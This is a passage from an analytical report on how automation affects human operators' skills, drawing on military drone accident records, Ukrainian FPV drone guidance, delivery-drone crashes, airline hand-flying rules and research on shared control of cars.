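The classic accident figures come from *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), a review of US military records by Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Williams explains that the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer needed an "external pilot", who stood near the landing area and flew the aircraft with a controller like a hobbyist's. When the aircraft flew towards this pilot, left and right were reversed. The Army's smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically.

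Landing errors accounted for 47% of the Hunter accidents that involved human factors and 68% of the Pioneer ones. These percentages exclude accidents with purely mechanical causes. A fair comparison of the two aircraft requires landing errors as a share of all accidents, which Williams's counts also provide.

| Aircraft | Who or what lands it | All accidents | Landing failures | Share of all accidents |
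|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 7 pilot errors | 22% |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 46 pilot errors | 19% |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 6 failures of the landing system | 25% |

These records don't show whether automatic landing was safer than landing by pilots. The automatic system looks no better on this measure, but the measure is a share of accidents, and calculating an accident rate would require the number of landings each aircraft made. The Shadow was also a different aircraft, with a landing system that was then fairly new.

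The figures show that automatic landing replaced one kind of failure with another, and that the Shadow's crew could do little about the new kind. The crew had no view from the aircraft during landing and relied on an observer to tell them when it had touched down. On one mission the landing system failed and damaged a Shadow. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken and the command never arrived. When the same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the waiting command stopped that aircraft's engine.

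Reaper pilots land the aircraft from a control station, using the view from a camera in its nose. Air Education and Training Command's *Road to Wings Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), an Air Force handbook of accidents for student crews, describes a pilot who was landing a heavy Reaper for the first time, in a crosswind. The pilot's corrections made the swings worse, and the aircraft bounced seven times before its landing gear broke. The Air Force had rushed the Reaper into service without a simulator suitable for teaching take-off and landing. The pilot had never acquired the skill, so the accident was a failure of training rather than a case of skill decay.

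In two other cases, crews were practising a glide to the runway with a simulated engine failure, which is risky in a real aircraft close to the ground. One crew was practising to keep its qualification current, and its aircraft stalled and hit the ground 900 feet short of the runway. The other aircraft struck power lines.

The Air Force has since moved towards automatic take-off and landing. Its crews had always landed by hand over a direct radio link because of the delay in the satellite link, as Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* explains. The size of the delay follows from the distance. A geostationary satellite orbits at about 36,000 km, so a signal that goes up and comes down again travels 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 seconds. The picture makes that trip, and then the pilot's command does. At 100 knots, or 51 metres per second, the aircraft covers

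51 × 0.48 ≈ 25 metres

before even an instant correction takes effect, and processing the video adds more. Corrections that late can easily set off the kind of bouncing that wrecked the heavy Reaper. Software on board has no such delay.

In a test completed in July 2021, an Air Force crew at one base in Nevada launched a Reaper from another, 55.6 miles away, with no launch crew beside the runway, according to Air Combat Command. The pilot activates a planned profile and monitors it. *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that students at the main Reaper school now qualify on the automatic system in a simulator. The system still requires a crew to supervise it.

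General Atomics, which makes the Reaper and sells its automated take-off and landing system, told FlightGlobal that automating these tasks had been proven to reduce the possibility of human error. The claim is plausible because the Hunter and Pioneer records contain many human errors, but a fair test would count all landing accidents per thousand landings, including those the software causes.

A crew flying a drone over a satellite link couldn't safely land it by hand if the automatic system failed, however skilled the crew had once been. The Air Force can let those crews lose the skill, provided that the aircraft can abandon a bad approach and try again, or a local crew can take over. Someone still has to be good at hand landing wherever the plan depends on it. The Air Force's training manual, *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023), accordingly sets separate practice requirements for crews who take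 off and land over the direct link.

### Knowing what the autopilot is doing

Some of the most instructive Reaper accidents happened at altitude rather than during landing, the most visible drone skill. In one, a mission crew took over a Reaper from the launch crew at 8,500 feet. The control station held instructions for the aircraft to follow if the link failed, including a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. When the pilot updated one of these settings, the others took effect too, and the Reaper began to climb. The surprised pilot selected "landing configuration", which switched off the autopilot, including its stall protection, and fixed the controls in their nose-high position. The pilot then reduced power, and the aircraft stalled, spun and crashed.

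Another crew flew into a thunderstorm and selected the same mode with the nose high. That Reaper also stalled, and the link dropped. When the link returned, it restored the nose-high setting, and the aircraft stalled again and fell into the sea.

Both pilots failed to get the nose down in time, which is partly a matter of manual skill. But the trouble began because the mode did something they didn't expect. Air Education and Training Command tells students to know "intimately" the differences between flying with the autopilot on and off. Pilots need this knowledge only because of automation, since an aircraft without an autopilot has no modes to confuse.

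Older designs made such mistakes easier. In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Williams (2006) describes a Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, whose pilot had to go through four menus to switch off the autopilot. This took about seven seconds, during which the stick did nothing. On another Predator, a crew handed the aircraft from one control station to another with the checklist steps out of order. This switched off the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Williams treats such transfers as one of three main flight-control problems, alongside reversed controls and automation.

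The Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, is the most automated of these drones. Planners program the whole flight in advance, from take-off to landing, and the crew monitors it. After one landing, a crew told a Global Hawk to taxi. A fault in the planning software had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the plan, and the aircraft accelerated until it ran off the runway at a turn. The crew needed to notice the wrong speed before sending the command, and practice in manual flying would not have helped them do that.

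### Whether drone pilots need to have flown

The US Air Force at first took its drone pilots from crewed aircraft. By 2008 it was short of drone pilots, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, ordered a trial to find out whether people without pilot training could learn the job (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*). In 2010 the service created a separate career for drone pilots. Pilots in that career made up 18% of its drone pilots in December 2013 and 64% six years later, according to GAO.

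Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an early class of drone pilots took a much shorter course than ordinary pilots, partly because another crew handled take-off and landing. The Air Force had decided that most of these drone pilots didn't need to know how to land an aircraft, so this was not a case of pilots losing a skill.

Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reports that one Air Force squadron found students from the new course needed more check rides (flights with an examiner) than students who had trained in crewed aircraft. It also quotes a major at the base where the Air Force taught launch and recovery, who called a private pilot's licence "a necessary foundation". This is reasonable evidence that flying experience helps people learn to take off and land, but weaker evidence about the rest of the job. The number of check rides measures how quickly students qualified rather than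 how well they flew a year later, and the Air Force hadn't assigned people to the two courses at random.

The Air Force still gives credit for crewed flying in its training manual. A mission crew member normally counts as experienced after 550 hours on the Reaper, but someone already experienced in a crewed aircraft needs only 300. The 250-hour difference reflects the Air Force's judgement rather than a measurement.

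The difference between the Predator's and the Shadow's accident records reflects the aircraft more than the people operating them. Human factors played a part in 8 of the 12 Predator accidents that Williams reviewed, but in only 5 of 24 for the Shadow. The Air Force put trained aviators in charge of Predators, while the Army trained enlisted soldiers to operate the Shadow. However, the Predator figures cover only the most serious accidents, and the Shadow's pilots didn't have to land it.

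Crewed flying probably teaches some things that matter on any large drone, such as respect for thunderstorms and how to talk to air traffic control, but a student can learn these in a classroom, a simulator and a few dozen hours in a light aircraft. The main argument for long experience in crewed aircraft is that it builds skill in hand-flying near the ground, and this argument weakens as automatic landing spreads.

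### Ukraine: after the pilot picks a target

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four propellers, flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Most carry explosives and blow up on impact. The pilot must constantly control the drone's tilt, direction and power by hand, whereas a consumer camera drone steadies itself when the pilot lets go. Both armies place jammers around valuable equipment, so the pilot can lose the link just as the drone nears its target.

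Terminal guidance addresses that last stretch. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington research institute CSIS published in 2025 after dozens of interviews, explains how it works. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target and selects it on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the camera picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections.

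The software therefore takes over the part that demands the fastest manual control, but it does not usually choose the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) also found that drones with this kind of machine vision still needed an operator to identify targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the state of the technology as "task-level autonomy". In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator.

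People involved in the war give large figures for the effect on success.

| Strikes | Reported success | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | Frontline operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| The same, with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Frontline operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
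| Ukraine's Hornet, which AI partly guides | Above 80% | A Russian Telegram channel |

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. The Hornet figure, which Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* relays, comes from the side with no reason to advertise the drone, but the channel could hardly have counted the Hornets that crashed unseen. Pilots may also save guided drones for clearer days and bigger targets, which would raise their success rate even if the software didn't help. Interviewees also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a hit, and such a strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

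CSIS also reports that units now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That sounds like separate confirmation, but it follows from the success rates. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones on average to get one hit:

1/0.12 ≈ 8 without guidance, and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 with it.

Anyone who believed the first set of figures would arrive at the second.

If the figures are roughly right, terminal guidance helps weak pilots far more than strong ones. It raises their success rate from 10–20%, the baseline CSIS uses for this comparison, to 70–80%, an increase by a factor of 3.5 to 8. For highly skilled pilots, the factor is 1.4 to 2.7. Terminal guidance therefore makes pilots more alike, as usually happens when a job is deskilled.

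Soldiers can learn to use one autonomous function in between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS. But someone still has to launch the drone, fly it for several kilometres in wind and poor light, and tell a real vehicle from a decoy. Drone schools therefore teach both manual and assisted flying.

Users disagree about how well the guidance works. A pilot in the Kharkiv region said a hit at about 20 kilometres would have been impossible without it (The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*). Another soldier, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on rough ground. They may disagree partly because they used it at different times. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one for every 200 drones it built that year. Trench Art, a commentary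 on the war, dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range drones to 2026.

### The cable that keeps the pilot flying

Both armies also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which have the opposite effect on skill. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the picture, and jammers cannot disrupt it, so the pilot can fly by hand all the way to the target.

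Fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*). That figure covers only one part of Ukraine's forces, and some fibre-optic drones may also carry guidance software. Still, it is strong evidence that AI has not yet made flying by hand obsolete at the front. A Ukrainian industry figure told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

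Pilots need some new skills to fly drones by cable. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, Molloy describes pilots flying down corridors and stairwells, where a radio signal would fail. In woodland they have to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging, which makes the drone easier to shoot down.

Ukraine's pilots are unlikely to lose these skills through disuse while the war lasts, because its forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. But their knowledge can go out of date. One of Molloy's interviewees said the technological race changed weekly. Simulators can help pilots keep up. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* that a free Ukrainian simulator added two interceptor drones, which chase other drones, in August 2026 so that operators could practise before the real aircraft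 reached them.

The greater risk is to soldiers who join later and learn only the assisted mode. They could do well until smoke, a decoy or a software fault defeats the target lock, and then lack the skill to fly manually. Nobody has published a test of this, but one would be easy to run in a simulator. Instructors could switch off the guidance without warning and compare pilots who had learned both modes with pilots who had learned only the assisted one.

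On long-range drones, work can pass quickly from the crew to the software. When CSIS interviewed an operator of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against oil refineries, the drone's final approach was still mainly manual. By June 2026, the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026)). The ministry described what the technology can do but gave no measure of how often it works. Much of the human skill in these missions is used before take-off. The Lyutyi operator worked from a plan of 15 to 20 pages, and routes could have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

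### Delivery drones

Civil delivery drones leave their pilots the least flying to do. The delivery companies Wing and Zipline run aircraft that take off, navigate and lower a package on a line without anyone steering. A remote pilot watches a map and alerts, and can tell an aircraft to hold, return or land. One pilot can supervise tens of aircraft at once, although the permitted number varies by operator and country.

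Such ratios would be impossible if the pilots had to fly the drones themselves. They are also higher than the five to ten drones that researchers considered practical for building inspections. A delivery pilot's work is mostly cognitive: noticing what the software has missed, such as a storm or a rescue helicopter, and deciding whether to pause the service. There may be very little of this work on a quiet day.

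An accident at Amazon shows why manual skill would add little. In December 2024, two of the company's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The NTSB investigated. In light rain, the laser sensors that measure height had given false readings, and the software concluded that the drones had landed. It cut the motors at roughly 200 feet. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from that height, about 60 metres, takes

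√(2 × 60 / 9.8) ≈ 3.5 seconds.

A pilot would have had to notice the shutdown, understand it and restart the motors in that time. An additional sensor to confirm contact with the ground could have prevented the shutdown, and Amazon's previous drone model had one.

A similar mistake had occurred in November 2000. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when damaged antennas caused its software to register an altitude of two feet. According to Williams, someone gave the command to land. The helicopter descended two feet, and its software registered a landing and shut down the engine.

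Supervisors can do more when a fault threatens several aircraft in turn. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. If one drone fails to detect a crane, others running the same software will tend to fail too. A person who noticed the first crash quickly enough could ground the rest of the fleet without any flying skill.

Even a successful emergency landing can cause trouble. In September 2022 a Wing drone made a precautionary landing near Brisbane and came down on overhead power lines, cutting off electricity to about 2,000 customers. Unlike a car, which can stop in its lane, a drone has to find somewhere to land, and a person looking at a picture of the site may be able to judge it better than the drone's software can.

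### When the link fails

Suppose that the link fails on a fraction q of flights, and that the software alone then gets the aircraft down safely with probability a. The chance of losing an aircraft this way on any one flight is

q × (1 − a).

If the control link fails permanently once in 500 flights and the software saves the aircraft 99% of the time, the operator loses an average of one aircraft per 50,000 flights. Raising the software's success rate to 99.5% halves the losses. The pilot's skill does not affect these losses, because no pilot can control the aircraft without the link.

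Once the link is lost, neither an earlier warning nor more practice helps the crew. Better radios and a second link reduce q, and better onboard software raises a.

Crews can still affect the outcome before the link fails. A Reaper crew chooses the heading and altitude that the aircraft will follow if contact is lost, and must update them as the aircraft moves. The crew that took over at 8,500 feet failed to correct one of those settings while the link was still working, and lost its aircraft. This planning is a cognitive task that people get little feedback on, because the link rarely drops and a bad plan has no consequences until it does.

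In Ukraine, a drone may lose its link to the pilot after the pilot has selected a target. Terminal guidance software can still complete the strike, but the pilot can no longer call it off if a civilian walks into view or the target turns out to be friendly. So although the software makes the drone easier to fly, it also makes it more important for the pilot to judge the target correctly before handing over control.

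### Which skills crews can give up

A skill is worth keeping if the software could realistically fail while the link still works and the crew has time to act. Hunter and Pioneer pilots no longer needed to be able to steer with reversed controls once an aircraft could land itself, because only the old landing method had required it. Delivery pilots don't need stick skills because they have no stick, and their aircraft would often fall before they could use one.

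Reaper crews, by contrast, may have minutes to deal with an unexpected climb or a failing engine, and the two stalled aircraft were flyable when the trouble began. Even if they never land an aircraft again, these crews need to recognise a stall, recover from it by hand, and know which mode the autopilot is in. FPV pilots need to be able to fly manually for as long as jamming, decoys and moving targets can defeat the guidance, and those whose drones are controlled through fibre-optic cables fly manually on every flight.

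If the Air Force stops using launch crews because automatic landing works, the remote pilots lose no skill they could have used. But the Air Force loses the only people who could have landed the aircraft by hand, so the automatic system has to work without them even when a sensor fails.

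## Ways to keep human skill

Airline pilots have to fly the plane if the automation fails, so airlines can't give up hand-flying as easily as the Air Force could give up its launch crews. Airlines maintain the skill through practice on ordinary flights and simulator training for rare failures. Car designers can instead make the machine share the work so that the driver keeps steering, or build a vehicle that reaches safety without anyone's help.

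### Practice by hand

The current American guidance on manual flying is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that airlines don't have to follow. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. Pilots can also practise with only part of the automation on, for example by steering while the autothrottle manages engine power. The captain decides when to practise after considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's condition.

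The FAA counts mental work as part of manual flying. A pilot who switches off the moving map and the flight director has to work out where the aircraft is and when to descend, work that the 747 pilots in Casner's study had largely stopped doing. The FAA also wants airlines to give relief pilots on long flights regular time at the controls, since a larger crew leaves each pilot with less practice.

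The FAA advises against setting hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is reasonable while nobody knows how many hours are enough, but without a quota, reluctant pilots can avoid practice and the FAA may not notice. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026).

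Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it supports hand-flying practice in training and, when feasible, on normal flights, but it wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. European airlines' policies range from requiring automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA recommends using flight data to check whether practice makes flying less precise. Hand-flying with passengers on board adds a small risk, but it may help pilots in a later emergency.

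The evidence that practice helps is mostly correlational. Gan and Gan report that in a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a hand-flown approach better than total experience did. But de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that the short-haul pilots, who landed more often, also flew different aircraft from the long-haul pilots.

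Some regulators set minimum amounts of practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year. Testing is useful because a pilot can make the required landings and still be unable to navigate without the computer. A remote-assistance company could adopt similar rules for each type of request, and supervise agents who return to a type they haven't handled recently.

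Private drivers can practise free of charge by switching the automation off on some trips. Tatel's averages suggest that even occasional practice prevents much of the loss of skill. However, a drive across town rarely includes an emergency stop, so this practice mainly preserves the skills drivers were least likely to lose.

### How often to refresh a skill

Solving the retention curve, R = 2^(−t/h), for time gives the longest acceptable gap between refreshers:

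t = h × log₂(1/R)

Here h is the skill's half-life and R is the share of it that must remain. For the illustrative six-month half-life used earlier and a target of 80%,

t = 6 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 6 × 0.32 ≈ 1.9 months,

or about two months. The table shows how much the answer depends on both numbers.

| Half-life of the skill | Gap that keeps 90% | Gap that keeps 80% | Gap that keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
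| 4 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 0.9 months | 1.9 months | 3.1 months |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 3.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 24 months | 3.6 months | 7.7 months | 12.3 months |

The target applies to the day before the next refresher, when skill is at its lowest. A person who refreshes on the 80% schedule has about 90% of the skill on average, and the average is the relevant figure for an emergency that could come on any day. The formula assumes that every refresher restores the full skill and that the person doesn't practice in between.

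It can also test an existing schedule. Waymo recertifies its remote agents every six months, which keeps an otherwise unpractised skill above 80% only if the skill's half-life is at least 6/0.32 ≈ 19 months. A yearly check would require a half-life of more than three years.

The weak point is the half-life, because hardly anyone has measured it for these skills. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, assumes that pilots lose half of their cognitive skill in four months and calculates an interval of 1.3 months. Leonidov also attributes a loss of 30% in four months to Casner's experiment, which would give an interval of 2.5 months. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so their experiment can't show how fast skill is lost.

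Leonidov considers training every six weeks impractical and proposes simulator sessions every three months. A table in the paper lists three months as enough to keep 80% of the skill, but on Leonidov's own curve only 59% of cognitive skill would remain after that time. Quarterly training could still be a sensible compromise, though the calculation doesn't support it.

Refreshers for manual skills may not need to be long. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointed straight ahead, then stopped for one or two years. They performed worse when they returned, but regained their earlier skill in about 15 minutes. A refresher lets people do this relearning before an emergency.

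The time needed for training depends mainly on how many people need it. If 300 remote assistants each spent two hours on a refresher every two months, the total would be 3,600 hours a year, the work of about two full-time employees. The same schedule for Tesla's 1.7 million paying users would take about 20 million hours a year of their own time.

### Rehearsing rare failures

Simulators let people practise failures that are too dangerous to practise for real or too rare to wait for. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard exercises in advance, such as a hand-flown approach on one engine, so doing well in them may be poor evidence of how they would cope with anything else. The agency suggests adding surprises and less familiar tasks, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. This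 advice fits Casner's experiment, in which earlier airline training with confusing instruments hadn't helped.

Under Leonidov's plan, pilots would practise basic hand-flying every three months and have a yearly session on stalls, unusual attitudes and complete loss of automation. They would also practise mental navigation and plan descents without the computer. In support, Leonidov collected 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airline crews lost control of an aircraft. In 41 of them, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. Pilots with fresh skills could make the same mistakes when surprised or distracted, so the count doesn't show how many of these accidents practice would have prevented. Leonidov expects the plan to add perhaps one simulator session a year, but gives no price and no measured benefit.

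Remote assistants don't need a full-motion simulator. Their employer could slip recorded scenes with known answers into an ordinary shift, much as Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that people check. The scoring has to include false alarms, because an agent who reports an active school bus in every scene would never miss one. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

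The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent who recognises 90% of active school buses and wrongly reports an active bus in 5% of other scenes scores 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.9. If the agent later recognises only 80%, with the same false alarm rate, the score falls to about 2.5.

With 100 scenes of each kind in both tests, the margin of error on one agent's change is about 0.7, too large to detect that drop. For the average change across 70 agents, the margin is less than 0.1. A fairly small number of planted scenes per agent could therefore be enough to detect whether a whole team is losing a skill, but identifying which agents are losing it would take many more.

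### What driver monitoring can fix

Several car models have cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road and warn a driver who isn't. Some systems also slow the car or lock the driver out of the automation after repeated warnings. These systems address inattention directly and work from the first day, whereas practice takes months to make a difference. They also cause attentive drivers little inconvenience.

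But a camera can't restore a skill. A lockout does make drivers steer by hand for a while, but only those who ignored the warnings, and it wasn't designed as training. Carmakers could make better use of the same equipment by recording how long each driver has gone without driving by hand and suggesting practice.

A camera also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about what the car will do, like those of the drivers who crashed on Pipkorn's test track, but information may help. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people who had never used driver assistance one of three kinds of training. One group read owners' manuals, another read a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and a third practised in a simulator. The material covered situations in which the systems may fail, such as a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle at the edge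 of the lane, roadworks or fog.

The illustrated guide improved people's understanding of the systems' limits the most, and it was far cheaper than a simulator. Its readers also switched on the two systems about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals. The researchers treat this as safer use, but people who use the systems more often also drive less by hand. The researchers did not test whether participants kept their driving skills.

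### Steering together or taking turns

In traded control, the person and the machine do the same task at different times. The car steers until the driver takes over, and then the driver steers alone. In shared control, both work at once. With haptic shared control, the driver feels the steering wheel push gently towards the software's planned path and can follow the push or resist it. The steering wheel stays connected to the front wheels, so the driver always feels what the car is doing.

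De Winter and colleagues wrote their article as a debate between the two approaches. In it, David Abbink argues for haptic shared control as long as the driver remains responsible when the automation fails. Airlines can trade control between pilots and autopilots because pilots are highly trained, work in pairs and usually have time to react, but drivers have none of these advantages. If drivers keep steering, Abbink expects them to stay alert, learn the software's limits by feel and lose less skill.

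Abbink's most striking evidence is a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control with the automation stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over control ran off the road.

Joost de Winter replies that a complete failure at that moment is rare, and that sharing control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed from the centre of the lane by an average of 7.4 cm with haptic help and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out the gain. Another problem is that the driver and the software push against each other if the software starts to change lanes when the driver wants to stay put, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off.

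De Winter's stronger objection is that a person who shares control can also spoil the automation's correct response. In another simulator experiment, the automation steered around a pedestrian. De Winter uses the results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the software steered correctly in 99% of them and into a crash in the other 1%. There would be 10 collisions with the software steering alone, 55 under shared control with strong guidance, and 228 under shared control with weak guidance. The 99% is an assumption, and Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act only when a human is too slow. The example is a good argument for automatic emergency manoeuvres, but it doesn't show who should steer between emergencies.

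Neither Abbink nor De Winter can show what shared control does to skill over time. Abbink's expectation is plausible, since drivers who steer all day are at least practising something. De Winter cites motor-learning research in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes held them back. That is a serious concern for new drivers but less relevant to experienced ones, who have already learned the movement and only need to keep it.

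Bastiaan Petermeijer, the third author, suggests a compromise that depends on the road. Traded control suits simple, well-structured roads, especially if the car can bring itself to safety. Shared control suits roads where the software's limits are hard to predict and the driver may have to correct it at any moment. On the most complicated streets, the driver may have to switch off even shared control. Petermeijer also notes that there is little evidence that a driver with both hands on the wheel will keep thinking about the road.

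Robotaxis now handle many city streets with nobody at the wheel, so automation can drive alone in more places than it could in 2022, when Abbink and Petermeijer recommended that driver and car share control. Their recommendation still applies to a private car that relies on its driver in those streets.

### Help that steps back

Shared control could be more useful for skill if it gave less help where the driver had something to learn. Srivastava and colleagues built Proximal State Nudging to do this. The method starts from ordinary blended control, in which a computer mixes the learner's input with that of an expert controller:

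car's input = α × expert's input + (1 − α) × learner's input

The number α sets the amount of help. If α is 0.8, and the expert would turn the wheel 20 degrees while the learner turns it 10, then the car responds as if someone had turned it 18. Unlike with haptic control, the car's response no longer matches the learner's steering.

The method next estimates where the learner can improve. For each situation, such as a particular position and speed before a bend, it compares how well people do from there with and without help. A small difference means the situation is either so easy that they don't need help or so hard that help barely improves their performance. A large difference means they can't yet manage the situation alone but could learn to. The method turns the difference into a score, φ, between 0 and 1.

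The software then looks a short way ahead at several possible paths. It rates each one by its average learning score and by how well it accomplishes the task, with equal weight on both in the experiments, and nudges the car towards the best. Finally, it reduces the help where there is most to learn:

new α = α × (1 − φ)

With α at 0.8, a situation that scores 0.1 gets 72% help, and one that scores 0.75 gets only 20%.

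Srivastava and colleagues first tested this method on software learners landing a simulated spacecraft, then on 60 people in two simulated driving tasks. Thirty were in the racing experiment, where this method was the assistance designed to teach, and the other 30 parked between two stationary cars. Both tasks had the same three kinds of practice: alone, with ordinary blended control or with the new method. The table compares collisions during practice and improvements in unassisted driving.

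| Result | New method against ordinary blended control | New method against practising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: lap time | About 5 times the improvement | Less improvement |
| Racing: smoothness and closeness to an expert's path | More improvement | More improvement |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Similarly few | Fewer than half as many |
| Parking from an unfamiliar angle | More than 7 times the improvement | More improvement |
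| Parking: collisions during practice | More | Less than 60% as many |

The largest gain, more than sevenfold, comes from one part of one task. When people parked from the angle they had practised, most differences between the groups were not statistically clear. The ratio also looks large because the comparison group, people with ordinary blended control, barely improved. The researchers suspect that people who practised racing alone improved their lap times most because they concentrated on lap times and neglected everything else.

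These results are good evidence that assistance need not prevent learning, at least within an hour. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted or study decay in experienced drivers. The method could work poorly for experienced drivers, because someone who drives equally well with and without help has a low learning score everywhere and so would keep getting nearly full help. If the scores were updated as the driver changed, the help would shrink only after the driver's skill had begun to fade. In the driving experiments, the scores came from other novices and stayed fixed.

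The method also needs an expert controller and a place where the learner can make mistakes safely. Steering a learner towards difficult situations is reasonable in a simulator or an empty car park, but much harder to justify on a busy road.

### Vehicles that reach safety alone

A vehicle that reaches a minimal risk condition unaided, usually by stopping, doesn't depend on a person's skill, attention or reaction time. Someone may still have to move it afterward, but that person has minutes to understand the situation and can be a mechanic who drives every day.

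Robotaxis already make millions of trips a month with nobody ready to take the wheel, which shows that vehicles can be designed to drive without a human backup. Automatic emergency braking likewise doesn't rely on the driver to react, but it covers only a single hazard. It acts in the last second or so before a crash, when even a well-practiced driver would be too slow.

However, a car can bring itself to safety only if it detects that something is wrong. Waymo's cars that drove into freeway construction zones did not stop for help first. Stopping can also create a new danger, as it did during San Francisco's power cut. The engineering is expensive too, because the vehicle needs backup brakes, steering, power and sensors. But a company pays to develop the software once and can use it in every vehicle, while it has to keep paying for human practice as long as it relies on people.

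### When practice is worth the cost

For a vehicle that depends on rescues,

failed rescues = rescues needed × chance that each one fails.

In the earlier example, the owner of a partly automated car has to rescue it about once in eight years, or 0.13 times a year. If one attempt in five fails, there are 0.026 failures a year. Practice that halves the owner's chance of failing cuts this rate to 0.013, and so does software that halves the car's mistakes. But if the better software leaves the owner so out of practice that two attempts in five fail, the rate returns to 0.026.

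Practice on the road has its own risk. Ordinary American driving injures about 0.75 people per million miles, so driving an extra 1,000 miles by hand each year would lead to at most one additional injury per 1,300 drivers, even if the automation would have prevented every injury. In this example, the practice would also prevent about 17 failed rescues among those drivers, so it would be worthwhile if more than one in 17 of those failures injured somebody. This assumes that practice halves the failures, which nobody has shown for drivers.

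Gan and Gan model a similar trade-off for organisations whose staff check work using an automated checker. In their simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises the share of errors caught from 87% to 99% while the checker is working. The organisation then stops paying for staff to practise. When the strong checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% under the weak checker. Over the long run, the organisation still misses only 8.8% of errors with the strong checker, compared with 15% with the weak one, because the checker usually works.

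These results come from a model, not measurements, but they help show when to pay for practice. An organisation that cares only about total mistakes may reasonably let its staff's skills fade. One that can't accept a bad result during a failure has to maintain a minimum level of skill. In the simulation, requiring staff to catch at least half of the errors during any failure raised costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong checker. Gan and Gan add that the reserve of skill can be small or even zero if the organisation can safely suspend the work, as a robotaxi does when it pulls over.

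Practice is therefore easiest to justify for airline pilots and the crews of large drones, who can't stop the aircraft and often have time to use their skills. Pooled remote staff are also cheap to train because there are few of them. Private drivers should be encouraged to drive by hand occasionally because it takes little effort, but this can't make them reliable at taking over within two seconds. A carmaker that depends on such takeovers would do better to design cars that don't need them.

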